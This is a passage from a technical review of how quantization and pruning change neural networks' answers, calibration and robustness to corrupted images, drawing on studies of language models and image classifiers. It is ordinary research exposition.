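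*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that an answer can flip only if the total variation is at least half the margin. The close call therefore needed a total variation of at least 0.05, and the confident answer would have needed 0.45. Without the margin, neither measure can show whether a particular answer has flipped, but an average over many inputs can still predict how many have.

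Perplexity, a standard score for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Dutta and colleagues point out that it can hide changes in the same way as accuracy, because some tokens become more likely while others become less so. These changes can cancel out on text written by people, but not on text sampled from the original model, where the expected rise in average loss is exactly the KL divergence between the original and compressed models.

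### From divergence to flips

Felicio also measured how divergence and flips are related in practice, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several types of quantization and unstructured pruning, removal of whole layers, and random noise in the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and checked at each position whether both ranked the same next token first. Any change in the top token counts as a flip here, whether or not it affects the correctness of an answer.

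The share of flipped tokens was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means roughly 4% of the model's next-token choices have changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio should be near one. Suppose only two tokens compete, and let g be the gap between their logits. Compression changes g by a small amount d, up or down with equal chance. If gaps near zero are evenly spread, with a share ρ of positions per unit of g, then a share ρd of positions have gaps small enough to flip. Half of these shift in the direction that flips them, so the flip rate is ρd/2. The leading token's probability p moves by about p(1 − p)d. Summing p(1 − p) over all gaps from zero to infinity gives ½, because p(1 − p) is the slope of p, which climbs from ½ to 1. Multiplying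 by ρd gives an average total variation of ρd/2, the same as the flip rate.

Real models differ from this picture in two ways that roughly cancel, though they need not. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. The margin-based limit would allow several times more flips than Felicio found.

The number of flips grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, so a method that cuts the divergence to a quarter only halves the flips. If compression shifts the logits by an amount proportional to ε, the gaps between them and the number of flips also change in proportion to ε. KL divergence grows as ε² because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. In Gemma 3 models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding, KL divergence was 29% to 57% of its level after ordinary rounding, while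 flips were 55% to 77% of theirs. The square-root rule held up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats. It broke down with 2-bit weights, where at least 94% of the top tokens changed.

### Why KL divergence misleads across texts

The constant in the square-root rule differs for each model and type of text. At a KL divergence of 0.01, anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipped. Felicio attributes most of this variation to taking the square root after averaging, which readers have to do because reports give KL divergence averaged over all tokens.

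Two texts of 100 tokens can have the same average KL divergence but different expected numbers of flips. If every token in the first has a divergence of 0.01, and one token in the second has a divergence of 1 while the rest have none, both texts average 0.01. But flips depend on the square root of the divergence at each token, which averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second, so the first should have about ten times as many flips. Ordinary prose is more like the first text. Written solutions to maths problems are more like the second, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

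This matters when a developer compares published figures. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with the lower divergence had more flips. KL divergence got the order wrong in 0.2% of pairs within one model and text, but in 10.8% across different models and texts, where total variation got it wrong in 1.3%.

Layer removal was the only form of structured pruning in the main experiment. It caused about 5% fewer flips than other methods at the same KL divergence, apparently because it changes the gap between the two leading tokens slightly less than random noise does. This result comes from 24 of the 802 cases. None of the nine kinds of alteration removed channels or attention heads, so the experiment did not test whether the same ratios hold for networks pruned with the Taylor criterion.

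Felicio also made predictions in advance and tested them on Python code. For eight of the original models, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. The predictions about KL divergence did much worse. For every model, at least one compression method missed the predicted curve by more than the 5.5% allowed, and one missed by 43%. This test was strict, and most of the earlier results would also have failed it. The code experiment did not include layer removal.

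Total variation sometimes failed too. In a further test on three new models, the typical ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo, below the range Felicio had predicted. When Felicio used one type of text to predict flips on another, the median error was 10% to 16% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL divergence.

### Flip rates on tests

The near one-to-one ratio applies to next tokens, but test answers can be much more stable. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, quantized the language model Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of results flipped, but the total variation was 0.56. Total variation covered every token that might follow the question, including many ways to begin a reply, while the test only compared the likelihoods of two given answers. With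 another 4-bit format, which keeps the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision, total variation was only 0.14 and 3.43% of results flipped.

A flip rate of zero can also be misleading. Qamar and colleagues found that two small models answered "true" to every question on a reading test, both before and after quantization. No answers flipped, and both models scored 62.2% each time because "true" was the correct answer to that share of the questions.

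*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) measures correctness agreement, the share of questions that the original and compressed models both get right. Its most striking example is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a test of choosing which of two nouns fits a sentence. The original and a 6-bit copy both scored 52%, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, so about 45% of the results changed between right and wrong. However, guessing would score about 50% on this test, and two independent guessers who each scored 52% would both be right about 27% of the time, so the example mostly shows that small changes to a model that is guessing can alter which questions it gets right.

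Rababah and colleagues also report a flip rate of 31.8% for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They subtracted the 68.2% of questions that both the original and the quantized copy answered correctly from 100%, so their figure includes all the questions that both got wrong. Their reported accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0% imply a flip rate of 15.4%, and most of those flips are right answers that became wrong, which the drop in accuracy does show. Almost all of that drop occurs between the original and the 8-bit copy, and accuracy hardly changes from 8 bits to 4. Qamar and colleagues used the same quantization software and found only about 1% flips for an 8-bit copy of Teuken-7B on MMLU. Some of the difference that Rababah and colleagues found may therefore come from how they tested the original.

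### Are flips harmful?

Because the original model makes mistakes too, some flips are improvements, including 50 of the 105 in the example of 1,000 questions. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, call these leapfrogs and call the losses drops. If V is the total number of flips, f is the fraction that are leapfrogs and N is the number of questions, then

new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

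Suppose a compressed model is tested on 1,000 questions, and 50 of its answers change from wrong to right while 55 change from right to wrong. Its score falls by 0.005, even though 105 answers changed. A compressed model can have many such changes and still match or beat the original, as long as at least half of them are from wrong to right.

Nikolić and colleagues, who work at a company that publishes quantized models, compared 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another on tests of coding, maths and other skills. Across all the versions, higher KL divergence went with lower scores. But among the versions closest to the original, the ones a developer would seriously consider, the rank correlation between KL divergence and score was 0.00 for one model and −0.24 for the other. KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips among these versions, at 0.94 and 0.55. There were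 only 16 or 17 close versions of each model, so the study could have missed a modest link between KL divergence and quality.

Felicio reports on two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same share of flipped tokens. The copy pruned by weight magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned by a method that also accounts for each weight's inputs gained 4.8. A flip rate counts a changed token the same way whether it is a harmless synonym or a wrong digit.

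The main evidence that flips signal real damage comes from MT-Bench, a free-form test of 80 two-part questions. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its 4-bit copies scored between 6.80 and 7.02. The losses were larger on the second part of each question, where scores fell from 7.35 to between 6.39 and 6.71. One question was what happens to a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. In the original's reply, the orbit would become larger and take longer, which is right for a slower circular orbit. In the 8-bit bitsandbytes copy's reply, it would become smaller but take longer, and in the 4-bit copy's, it would become smaller and take the same time.

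But the grades are noisy. The 8-bit GPTQ copy, which had almost no flips on MMLU, also lost 0.2 points, and one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 13B gained 0.3. The example replies come from about 30 that the researchers judged worse, so they don't show how common such failures are. The results suggest that the compressed 70B models got worse at open-ended tasks, but they don't establish that flips on multiple-choice tests reliably predict this.

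Small differences between compressed models deserve even more caution. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports that two 4-bit versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, although 9.1% of the results changed in one direction between the two versions and 8.5% in the other. Changing only the sample of text used to quantize the model was enough to reverse which version scored higher, so a claim that two versions are equivalent needs a statistical test.

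Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when a developer needs a model for one task and has a test that closely matches it. Agreement with the original model matters more when other software relies on the model's outputs. Xu and colleagues give the example of systems that save time by stopping at an early layer once the model is confident enough. A threshold set for the original model's probabilities may stop the compressed model too early or too late. Stored answers and automatic checks for unexpected changes between versions also depend on exact agreement.

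Speculative decoding slows down when its two models disagree. A model that needs less compute, which may be a compressed copy of the original, drafts several tokens, and the original checks them together and keeps those it accepts. When the models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of acceptance at each position is exactly one minus the total variation. When they always choose the top token, a draft token survives only if both models rank it first. Felicio used total variation to predict the acceptance rate in a working system of this second kind, with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. The original's checks keep the final text faithful to it, so flips don't reduce quality.

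Flips can also matter to the people who receive the answers. If a compressed medical classifier loses 55 correct diagnoses and gains 50, it harms some patients and benefits different ones. The patients whose diagnoses change, like the images whose labels change when an image classifier is pruned, are not necessarily a random sample.

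## Does a pruned network still know how sure it should be?

Not reliably. Pruning can change how confident a network is without changing any of its answers, and the new confidence may match its accuracy better or worse than the old. Researchers usually measure this match with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the network's predictions by confidence into groups, called bins, and take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

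ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m of the n predictions fall in bin m. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 24 of the 40 right (60%). Pruning then changes no answers but raises the confidences to 0.98 and 0.8:

| | 60 predictions, 80% right | 40 predictions, 60% right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
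| Before pruning | Confidence 0.9, gap 0.1 | Confidence 0.6, gap 0 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06 |
| After pruning | Confidence 0.98, gap 0.18 | Confidence 0.8, gap 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.188 |

Both networks are 72% accurate, but the pruned network's ECE is three times as high. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence below 0.75 to a doctor, the doctor would check 40 of the original network's answers, including 16 of its 28 errors, but would see none of the pruned network's errors.

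### What ECE misses

ECE depends on the choice of bins, because opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions. Fifty have confidence 0.81, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 have confidence 0.89, and 40 of those are right. The network is underconfident by 0.09 on the first group and overconfident by 0.09 on the second, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

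Narrower bins would reveal this, but each would hold fewer predictions, so its accuracy would depend more on chance. This chance variation raises ECE, because gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it in either direction. One test discussed below has 277 two-option questions. On a test of that size, a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 0.04 if its confidences were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Small changes in ECE on small tests are therefore weak evidence that calibration has changed.

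*Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (2024) describes two variants of ECE. Adaptive ECE puts the same number of predictions in every bin. Classwise ECE measures the error for each class, because ordinary ECE uses only the probability of the network's top answer. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) also criticises ECE for giving all predictions equal importance, when the confident ones often matter most in practice.

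ECE can also fall while a network becomes less useful. If the network in the example gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

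In the example, AUROC is 0.62 both before and after pruning, because pruning doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. If every answer had a confidence of 0.72, AUROC would be 0.5. So AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, while ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy.

### Pruned image classifiers

Early results for image classifiers were encouraging. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned VGG and ResNet networks that classify the small images of CIFAR-10. They tested pruning ratios from 10% to 70% and ran each experiment three times.

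| What they removed | Networks | Highest ratio at which ECE was similar to the original's or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights with the smallest magnitudes | VGG-19, PreResNet-110 | 70% on both, and lower than the original's at every ratio |
| Filters with the smallest weights | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | 50% on both |
| Channels with the smallest batch-normalization scales | VGG-19, ResNet-164 | 40% on VGG-19, 50% on ResNet-164 |

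Beyond these ratios, ECE did not rise much. Calibration on artificially corrupted images was also not much worse than that of the original networks. Mitra and colleagues conclude that pruned networks can be well calibrated, and that unstructured pruning can even improve calibration.

The ratios for filters make the pruning sound more drastic than it was, because they cover only the layers selected for pruning. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues pruned one of the two filter layers in each block of the first third of the network, where the layers are narrowest. In the standard ResNet-110, halving those filters removes between 2% and 3% of all the weights. Such a small change would be unlikely to ruin the calibration.

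Recovery training is a bigger complication, because the pruned networks had 40 extra passes through the training data and Mitra and colleagues describe no such training for the originals. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training. They also chose what to remove by the size of weights or scales, so their results don't directly cover the Taylor criterion.

### Language models with fewer attention layers

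Results for language models are less reassuring. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed the attention part of up to 16 layers, one at a time, and kept the feed-forward part. They tested five models with 32 or 36 layers each: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3. They started with the attention layers that changed their inputs least, as measured on about 16,000 tokens of web text, and they describe no recovery training.

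The researchers tested every model on eight datasets, for a total of 40 model-dataset combinations. Removing eight attention layers lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points in 36 of them. By their count, pruning worsened calibration in 22 of the 24 combinations for Mistral and the Llama models, but in only 9 of the 16 for Qwen.

However, most of the damage came late. After eight removals, when accuracy was still mostly intact, ECE had risen in 22 of the 40 combinations and fallen in 17. After sixteen it had risen in 31 and fallen in nine, but by then many of the models had also lost a lot of accuracy. These four cases show how differently the two measures can move:

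| Model and test | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 8 | 77.7% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.071 |
| Llama-3 8B, school science questions (ARC Easy) | 16 | 81.5% → 56.4% | 0.076 → 0.232 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 3 | 85.8% → 73.5% | 0.226 → 0.085 |
| Qwen-3 4B, sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 13 | 89.9% → 89.9% | 0.088 → 0.023 |

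The Llama-2 case is the worrying one because an accuracy test would have shown almost no change. In the Mistral case, the model got much worse while its ECE improved. Something similar happened to Mistral on BoolQ, where ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.027 over twelve removals as accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.2%. After sixteen removals, accuracy was 50.1% and ECE was 0.220. These figures are consistent with an average confidence that stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8 throughout. Accuracy would then have started above the model's confidence and ended below it.

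Qwen's calibration mostly improved on sentiment tests, which ask whether a text is positive or negative. For the 8B version, ECE after sixteen removals was lower than the original's on all three tests, although accuracy had dropped by eight to ten points. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering both. But the Qwen-3 4B result on SST-2 doesn't fit this account, because accuracy had not fallen after thirteen removals. A simpler possibility is that the original was overconfident and pruning made it less so. The improvement was gone after three more removals, when accuracy on SST-2 was 50.9% and ECE was 0.461.

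Tropeano and colleagues also observed that calibration often moved independently of accuracy on tests with short answers. They counted this in all 15 sentiment combinations but only 5 of the 15 multiple-choice ones. They offer two untested explanations. A one-token answer such as "positive" may expose confidence to any disturbance of that token, while longer answers average the disturbances out. Some attention heads may also matter for confidence but not for accuracy.

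Some of the instability may reflect models that could barely do the task. Llama-2 scored 49.1% on SST-2 at 15 of the 16 pruning depths, which suggests that it was giving the same answer every time. Its ECE rose from 0.250 to 0.391, but its accuracy was already near chance. Llama-3's accuracy at judging tweets rose from 52.0% to 62.4% after eight removals, then fell to 38.7% after nine, while its ECE jumped from 0.082 to 0.304. Each test used a single prompt, so a different wording might have produced different jumps.

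In the same experiments, Tropeano and colleagues measured whether explanations of the models' answers remained faithful, meaning that they identify what the model relied on. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that estimate the importance of each word or token by changing the input and observing the output. They then deleted the tokens ranked most important and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. A large fall, which they call high comprehensiveness, suggests that the explanation was faithful. They also tested keeping only the important tokens, which should hardly lower confidence if the explanation is faithful.

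In the same study, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. For Llama-2 on BoolQ, the same eight removals that more than doubled ECE cut comprehensiveness under LIME from 0.282 to 0.112. For Llama-3 on the same test, removing one attention layer cut comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088, but removing two more brought it back to 0.369, while accuracy stayed at 82%.

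But both measures of faithfulness depend on the model's confidence. If a model becomes less confident overall, removing tokens can reduce its confidence by less, so comprehensiveness can fall even if the explanation is as good as before. Tropeano and colleagues raise this possibility. They also compared the explanations with words that four people had marked as relevant, and found that the agreement changed little. An explanation of a pruned model may therefore look as sensible as before while describing the model's behaviour less well, but this comparison used at most a few dozen texts per dataset.

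### Why the two sets of results differ

The most obvious difference is recovery training, which the image classifiers had and the language models did not. The usual training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so 40 passes through CIFAR-10 gave the classifiers a chance to adjust their probabilities on the same task that Mitra and colleagues then tested. The BERT experiments showed that retraining does not always restore the original network's probabilities, but a network can be well calibrated without matching them.

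The size and type of the removed unit may also matter. Removing attention from a quarter or half of a language model's layers is much cruder than narrowing some of an image classifier's layers. The tasks also differ, since the image classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the ten categories in the test, while the language models worked from a prompt without examples.

The network's confidence before pruning probably matters too, because pruning that lowers confidence will help an overconfident network and hurt an underconfident one. Neither group varied these factors one at a time. Giving the original image classifiers the same 40 extra training passes, or retraining the pruned language models, would show how much of the disagreement comes from training.

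### Quantization and confidence

Quantization also changes confidence. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina et al., 2024) compared the average probability that models gave to the correct answer before and after quantization. On ARC Easy, it fell from 70.2% to 65.0% for one seven-billion-parameter model, but only from 76.8% to 75.8% for another. The first model also became less confident overall, spreading its probability more evenly over the options after quantization.

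*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes the wider findings of that work: 4-bit quantization increased calibration error and had the most effect on questions where the original model was already uncertain. The second finding agrees with the earlier account of margins, in which close decisions are the easiest to change.

Cacioli tested whether quantization affects confidence equally across areas of knowledge. Llama-3 8B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions with 16-bit weights and in a compressed format of roughly 5 bits. In both formats, AUROC was highest for arts, followed by history, geography and science. Cacioli also ranked the areas by M-ratio, which divides the quality of a model's confidence judgements by an estimate of how well it does the task. This ranking changed completely between formats, with arts last at 5 bits (0.606)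 and first at 16 bits (1.542).

Cacioli attributes the reversal to the divisor, which quantization shifted by different amounts in different areas. The reversal had already spoiled an attempt to train the model to judge its confidence better in its weakest area. Cacioli had identified that area on the 5-bit version but tested the training at 16 bits, where the area was no longer weak, and found no measurable benefit.

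Four areas are too few to support much of a conclusion. The reported rank correlation between the two M-ratio orders is 0.00, while the published ranks give −0.2, and neither value is meaningful with four items. Two random orders of four items would match exactly by chance one time in 24. The model picked its tokens partly at random, so even two runs in the same format would have differed somewhat. The safest lesson is that a ratio of two noisy estimates can change a lot after a small change to the model.

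### Choosing scoring data to preserve doubt

If quantization disturbs uncertain answers most, it might help to include such answers in the scoring data. Yang and colleagues tested this on eight language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine datasets. They gave each candidate question a doubt score,

b = 1 − (p_1 − p_2)

where p_1 and p_2 are the original model's two highest probabilities. A question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 scores 0.98, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1. They then mixed the most doubtful questions with ordinary text and ran a standard 4-bit quantizer, GPTQ, without altering it.

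The mixture worked well for deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question. With ordinary Wikipedia text as scoring data, the quantized models agreed with the originals on 74.5% of these decisions. When three quarters of the examples were doubtful questions, agreement rose to 85.0%. Random question-and-answer text reached 82.7%, so most of the gain came from using scoring data that resembled the task, and selecting doubtful questions added less. Using only doubtful questions gave 80.8%.

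On six multiple-choice datasets, the same mixture did worse than several simpler choices, giving 81.8% agreement compared with 83.6% for randomly chosen examples in the format of the task. The highest agreement, 86.4%, came from a different quantizer, bitsandbytes NF4, which needs no scoring data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best scoring data depends on which behaviour one wants to preserve. The NF4 result also suggests that the choice of quantizer can matter more than the choice of scoring data.

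The doubtful mixture did not improve calibration. ECE was worse than the original model's in 62.5% of the model and dataset combinations with the mixture, and in 58.3% with Wikipedia text.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a network after compression. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before computing the probabilities:

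p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more so. Engineers choose the temperature by minimizing the loss on labelled examples not used in training, which takes very little computation and doesn't change the weights.

In the example of 100 predictions, if each question has two options, a temperature of 2.8 would lower the pruned network's confidences from 0.98 and 0.8 to about 0.80 and 0.62. ECE would fall from 0.188 to about 0.01, below the original network's 0.06. But the temperature has to be fitted to the pruned network. The best temperature for the original network, about 1.55, would lower the pruned network's ECE only to about 0.12.

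Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so it cannot undo a flip or improve accuracy. With two options, it also leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps answers in the same order of confidence, though with more options that order can shift somewhat. Tropeano and colleagues report neither AUROC nor ECE after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling might therefore remove some of the damage they measured, while some might be a real loss of the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

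Yang and colleagues also measured how far recalibration moves a quantized model's outputs from the original's. With an adaptive form of temperature scaling, the two models still agreed on 82.5% of answers, but the average distance between their probabilities grew by about 40%. More flexible adjustments, which can change the answers, raised accuracy from 68.3% to as much as 70.3% but cut agreement to about 77%.

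Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, tested directly whether an old temperature carries over. They pruned inputs and left the weights alone, so their results are only indirect evidence about pruned networks. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, represents each image as 576 tokens. Pruning methods keep some of these and discard the rest to save time. Here is the ECE on yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, with 64 tokens kept:

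| Method | Without scaling | With the original's temperature | With a newly fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| FastV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention | 0.214 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| DivPrune, which keeps tokens that differ from one another | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.011 |

Reusing the temperature fitted before pruning barely helped FastV and worsened DivPrune's good calibration. Refitting the temperature after pruning fixed most of FastV's ECE but not its AUROC, which had fallen from 0.801 to 0.674 because pruning had removed visual evidence. When any of seven pruning methods removed every token showing the object, accuracy fell from 59% to 17%, while average confidence barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.82. For questions where FastV had removed the whole object, restoring up to eight of the object's tokens raised accuracy from 5.0%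 to 64.6%.

Tan and colleagues could repair the ranking only by giving the recalibration step the model's answer as well as its confidence. This raised FastV's AUROC to 0.832 because most of the errors were "no" answers about objects that were in the picture, so the step could learn to lower the confidence of "no" answers. Open-ended answers have no such simple pattern for the step to use.

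## Do pruned networks cope with corrupted and unfamiliar inputs?

Lightly pruned image classifiers usually handle corrupted images about as well as the original networks. Heavier pruning can lower accuracy on corrupted images even when accuracy on clean ones stays about the same. The size of the loss depends on the network, the pruning method and the kind of corruption.

If fog or sensor noise spoils a photograph of a cat, a network should still answer "cat". Such photographs test its robustness to distribution shift. If the photograph shows something outside all of the network's categories, every answer is wrong, so the network should give a score that marks the input as unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

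The standard tests of robustness are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They consist of ordinary test images damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Researchers normally train a network on clean images and use the damaged ones only for testing. Unpruned networks do badly on them too. In experiments by Mitra and colleagues, accuracy fell from over 90% on clean images to under 55% at the highest severity.

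### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how much of a network one can remove before it gets noticeably worse. Their measure, the prune potential, is the largest share of weights r that one can remove while the error on a given kind of image D rises by at most half a percentage point:

P(D) = max r such that error_r(D) − error_0(D) ≤ 0.5 points

They pruned in rounds, repeated the full training schedule after each one, and tested the results on clean images and on corrupted images of middling severity. These are some of the prune potentials for clean images, followed by the average over the corruptions:

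| Network and training images | Removing individual weights | Removing whole filters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% → 66.7% | 65.0% → 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% → 80.9% | 85.4% → 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% → 95.7% | 86.2% → 75.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% → 63.6% | 13.7% → 13.5% |

A pruned VGG16 can match the unpruned network's accuracy on clean images with 2% of the weights, but on corrupted images it needs about 19% on average. WRN16-8, a network with unusually wide layers, can be pruned just as far on clean images and almost as far on corrupted ones. The two networks' accuracy on clean images therefore did not predict which one would need many more weights on corrupted images.

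Filter pruning had a lower potential than weight pruning in every row. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that removing whole filters is a harder problem, so the pruned network keeps fewer of the original's properties. However, the drop in potential from clean to corrupted images was not always larger for filter pruning. ResNet-18's filter-pruning potential hardly changed because it was already very low on clean images.

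The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. ResNet-20's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images fell with pruning much as it did on clean images, but the network's prune potential was close to zero on three types of random noise.

A potential of zero can result from little damage. If the lightest pruning raises the error on noisy images by 0.6 points, just over the half-point limit, the potential is zero even if heavier pruning adds little more. Accuracy on noisy images also varied more from run to run, so chance alone could push a network over the limit. Liebenwein and colleagues found the same trends with other limits, but the damage is clearer from excess error, which is the rise in a network's error from clean images to corrupted ones. If the original's error goes from 8% to 25% and the pruned network's goes from 8.4% to 27.4%, their excess errors are 17 and 19 points, a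 difference of 2. For ResNet-20, this difference reached at least 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning, and it tended to grow as more of the network was removed. This is a real loss, but it is small compared with the harm that corruption does to any network.

Training on corrupted images recovered much of the lost prune potential. Liebenwein and colleagues added nine types of corruption to the training and retraining images and tested on the remaining types. They could then prune about 85% of ResNet-20's weights, the same share as for clean images under ordinary training. The potential was still much lower for some of the corruptions left out of training. The test was also fairly mild, because noise, blur, weather and digital effects appeared in both the training and the test images.

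They advised against any pruning if unexpected shifts in the data may occur in use. This seems too strict for a network like WRN16-8, but an engineer would have to test a network on corrupted images to find out whether it is similar.

### Pruned networks that did better

Diffenderfer and colleagues showed in 2021 that some pruned networks were more robust to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions than the originals, according to *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022). The later paper, which shares three authors with the earlier one, examines when such gains occur. It covers three architectures and six ways of removing 50% to 95% of the individual weights.

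Fridovich-Keil and colleagues sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency, which is how quickly a corruption varies across the image. Fog and brightness changes vary slowly, so they have low frequency. Noise differs from one pixel to the next, so it has high frequency, and blur lies in between. A network's accuracy on clean images usually predicted its accuracy under low-frequency corruption, regardless of the pruning method, but did not reliably predict its accuracy under noise. One family of methods, called initialization lottery tickets, made networks more robust to noise, and within that family, networks with lower clean accuracy sometimes did better on noisy images.

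These methods start with random weights and search for a subset that already classifies images well, without ever training the weights. One of the two methods also reduces every remaining weight to one of two values. Neither method can produce a smaller copy of an existing network, so their success with noise doesn't contradict the poor results that Liebenwein and colleagues got by pruning trained networks.

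This doesn't fully settle the conflict, because some of the robust networks of 2021 came from methods that do train the weights. Part of the remaining difference may come from how robustness is measured. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues study effective robustness, which means doing better on shifted images than clean accuracy would predict from the trend across many networks. Suppose the trend predicts 70% accuracy on corrupted images for a network with 92% on clean ones, and 66% for a network with 90%. A pruned network that scores 90% on clean images and 68% on corrupted ones is effectively robust, but an original that scores 92% and 70% beats it on both, and prune potential would count the pruned network's result as a failure.

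### Newer tests on corrupted images

The results of the 2024 benchmark by Mitra and colleagues look more reassuring. In the same pruned networks they tested for calibration, accuracy on corrupted images mostly stayed level or improved at every severity of corruption. The exception was ResNet-164, whose accuracy began to fall once pruning had removed about 60% of its channels. They conclude that pruning does not harm robustness to natural corruption.

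Most of this fits with the older results. VGG16's average potential for weight pruning on corrupted images was 81%, and Mitra and colleagues pruned the similar VGG-19 by at most 70%. As with calibration, the very light filter pruning of ResNet-110 and the extra training may have helped. Averaging over all 15 corruptions could also hide a problem with noise. If accuracy fell by 5 points on the three types of noise and rose by 1 point on the other twelve, the average would fall by only 0.2 points.

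Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, removed a much larger share, but only from the last layer. ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent image classifier, ends with 1,024 channels that summarise the image. Shu kept 103 of them, left the earlier layers untouched, and trained a new linear classifier on the channels that remained. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, went from 88.23% to 87.50%. On corrupted versions of the images it went from 62.77% to 61.23%. The same experiment on three other networks gives these losses in percentage points:

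| Network | 90% removed, clean | 90% removed, corrupted | 98% removed, clean | 98% removed, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.7 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27.3 | 22.8 |

Only ConvNeXt-Base lost far more accuracy points on corrupted images than on clean ones. But accuracy is lower on corrupted images to begin with, so losing the same number of points there means losing a larger share of the correct answers. With 98% of its channels removed, ResNet-18 lost 35% of its correct answers on clean images and 46% on corrupted ones.

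Shu chose the channels with a rule that favours strong responses that don't duplicate one another. The rule helped at 98%, but at 90% a random choice did just as well on clean images (87.51%). The last layer of ConvNeXt-Base is evidently very redundant. We can infer little from this about pruning a whole network, because the earlier layers still run in full and the saving is tiny. When Liebenwein and colleagues removed filters throughout ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they reached the half-point limit after removing only 13.7% of the weights.

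### Pruning for a new domain

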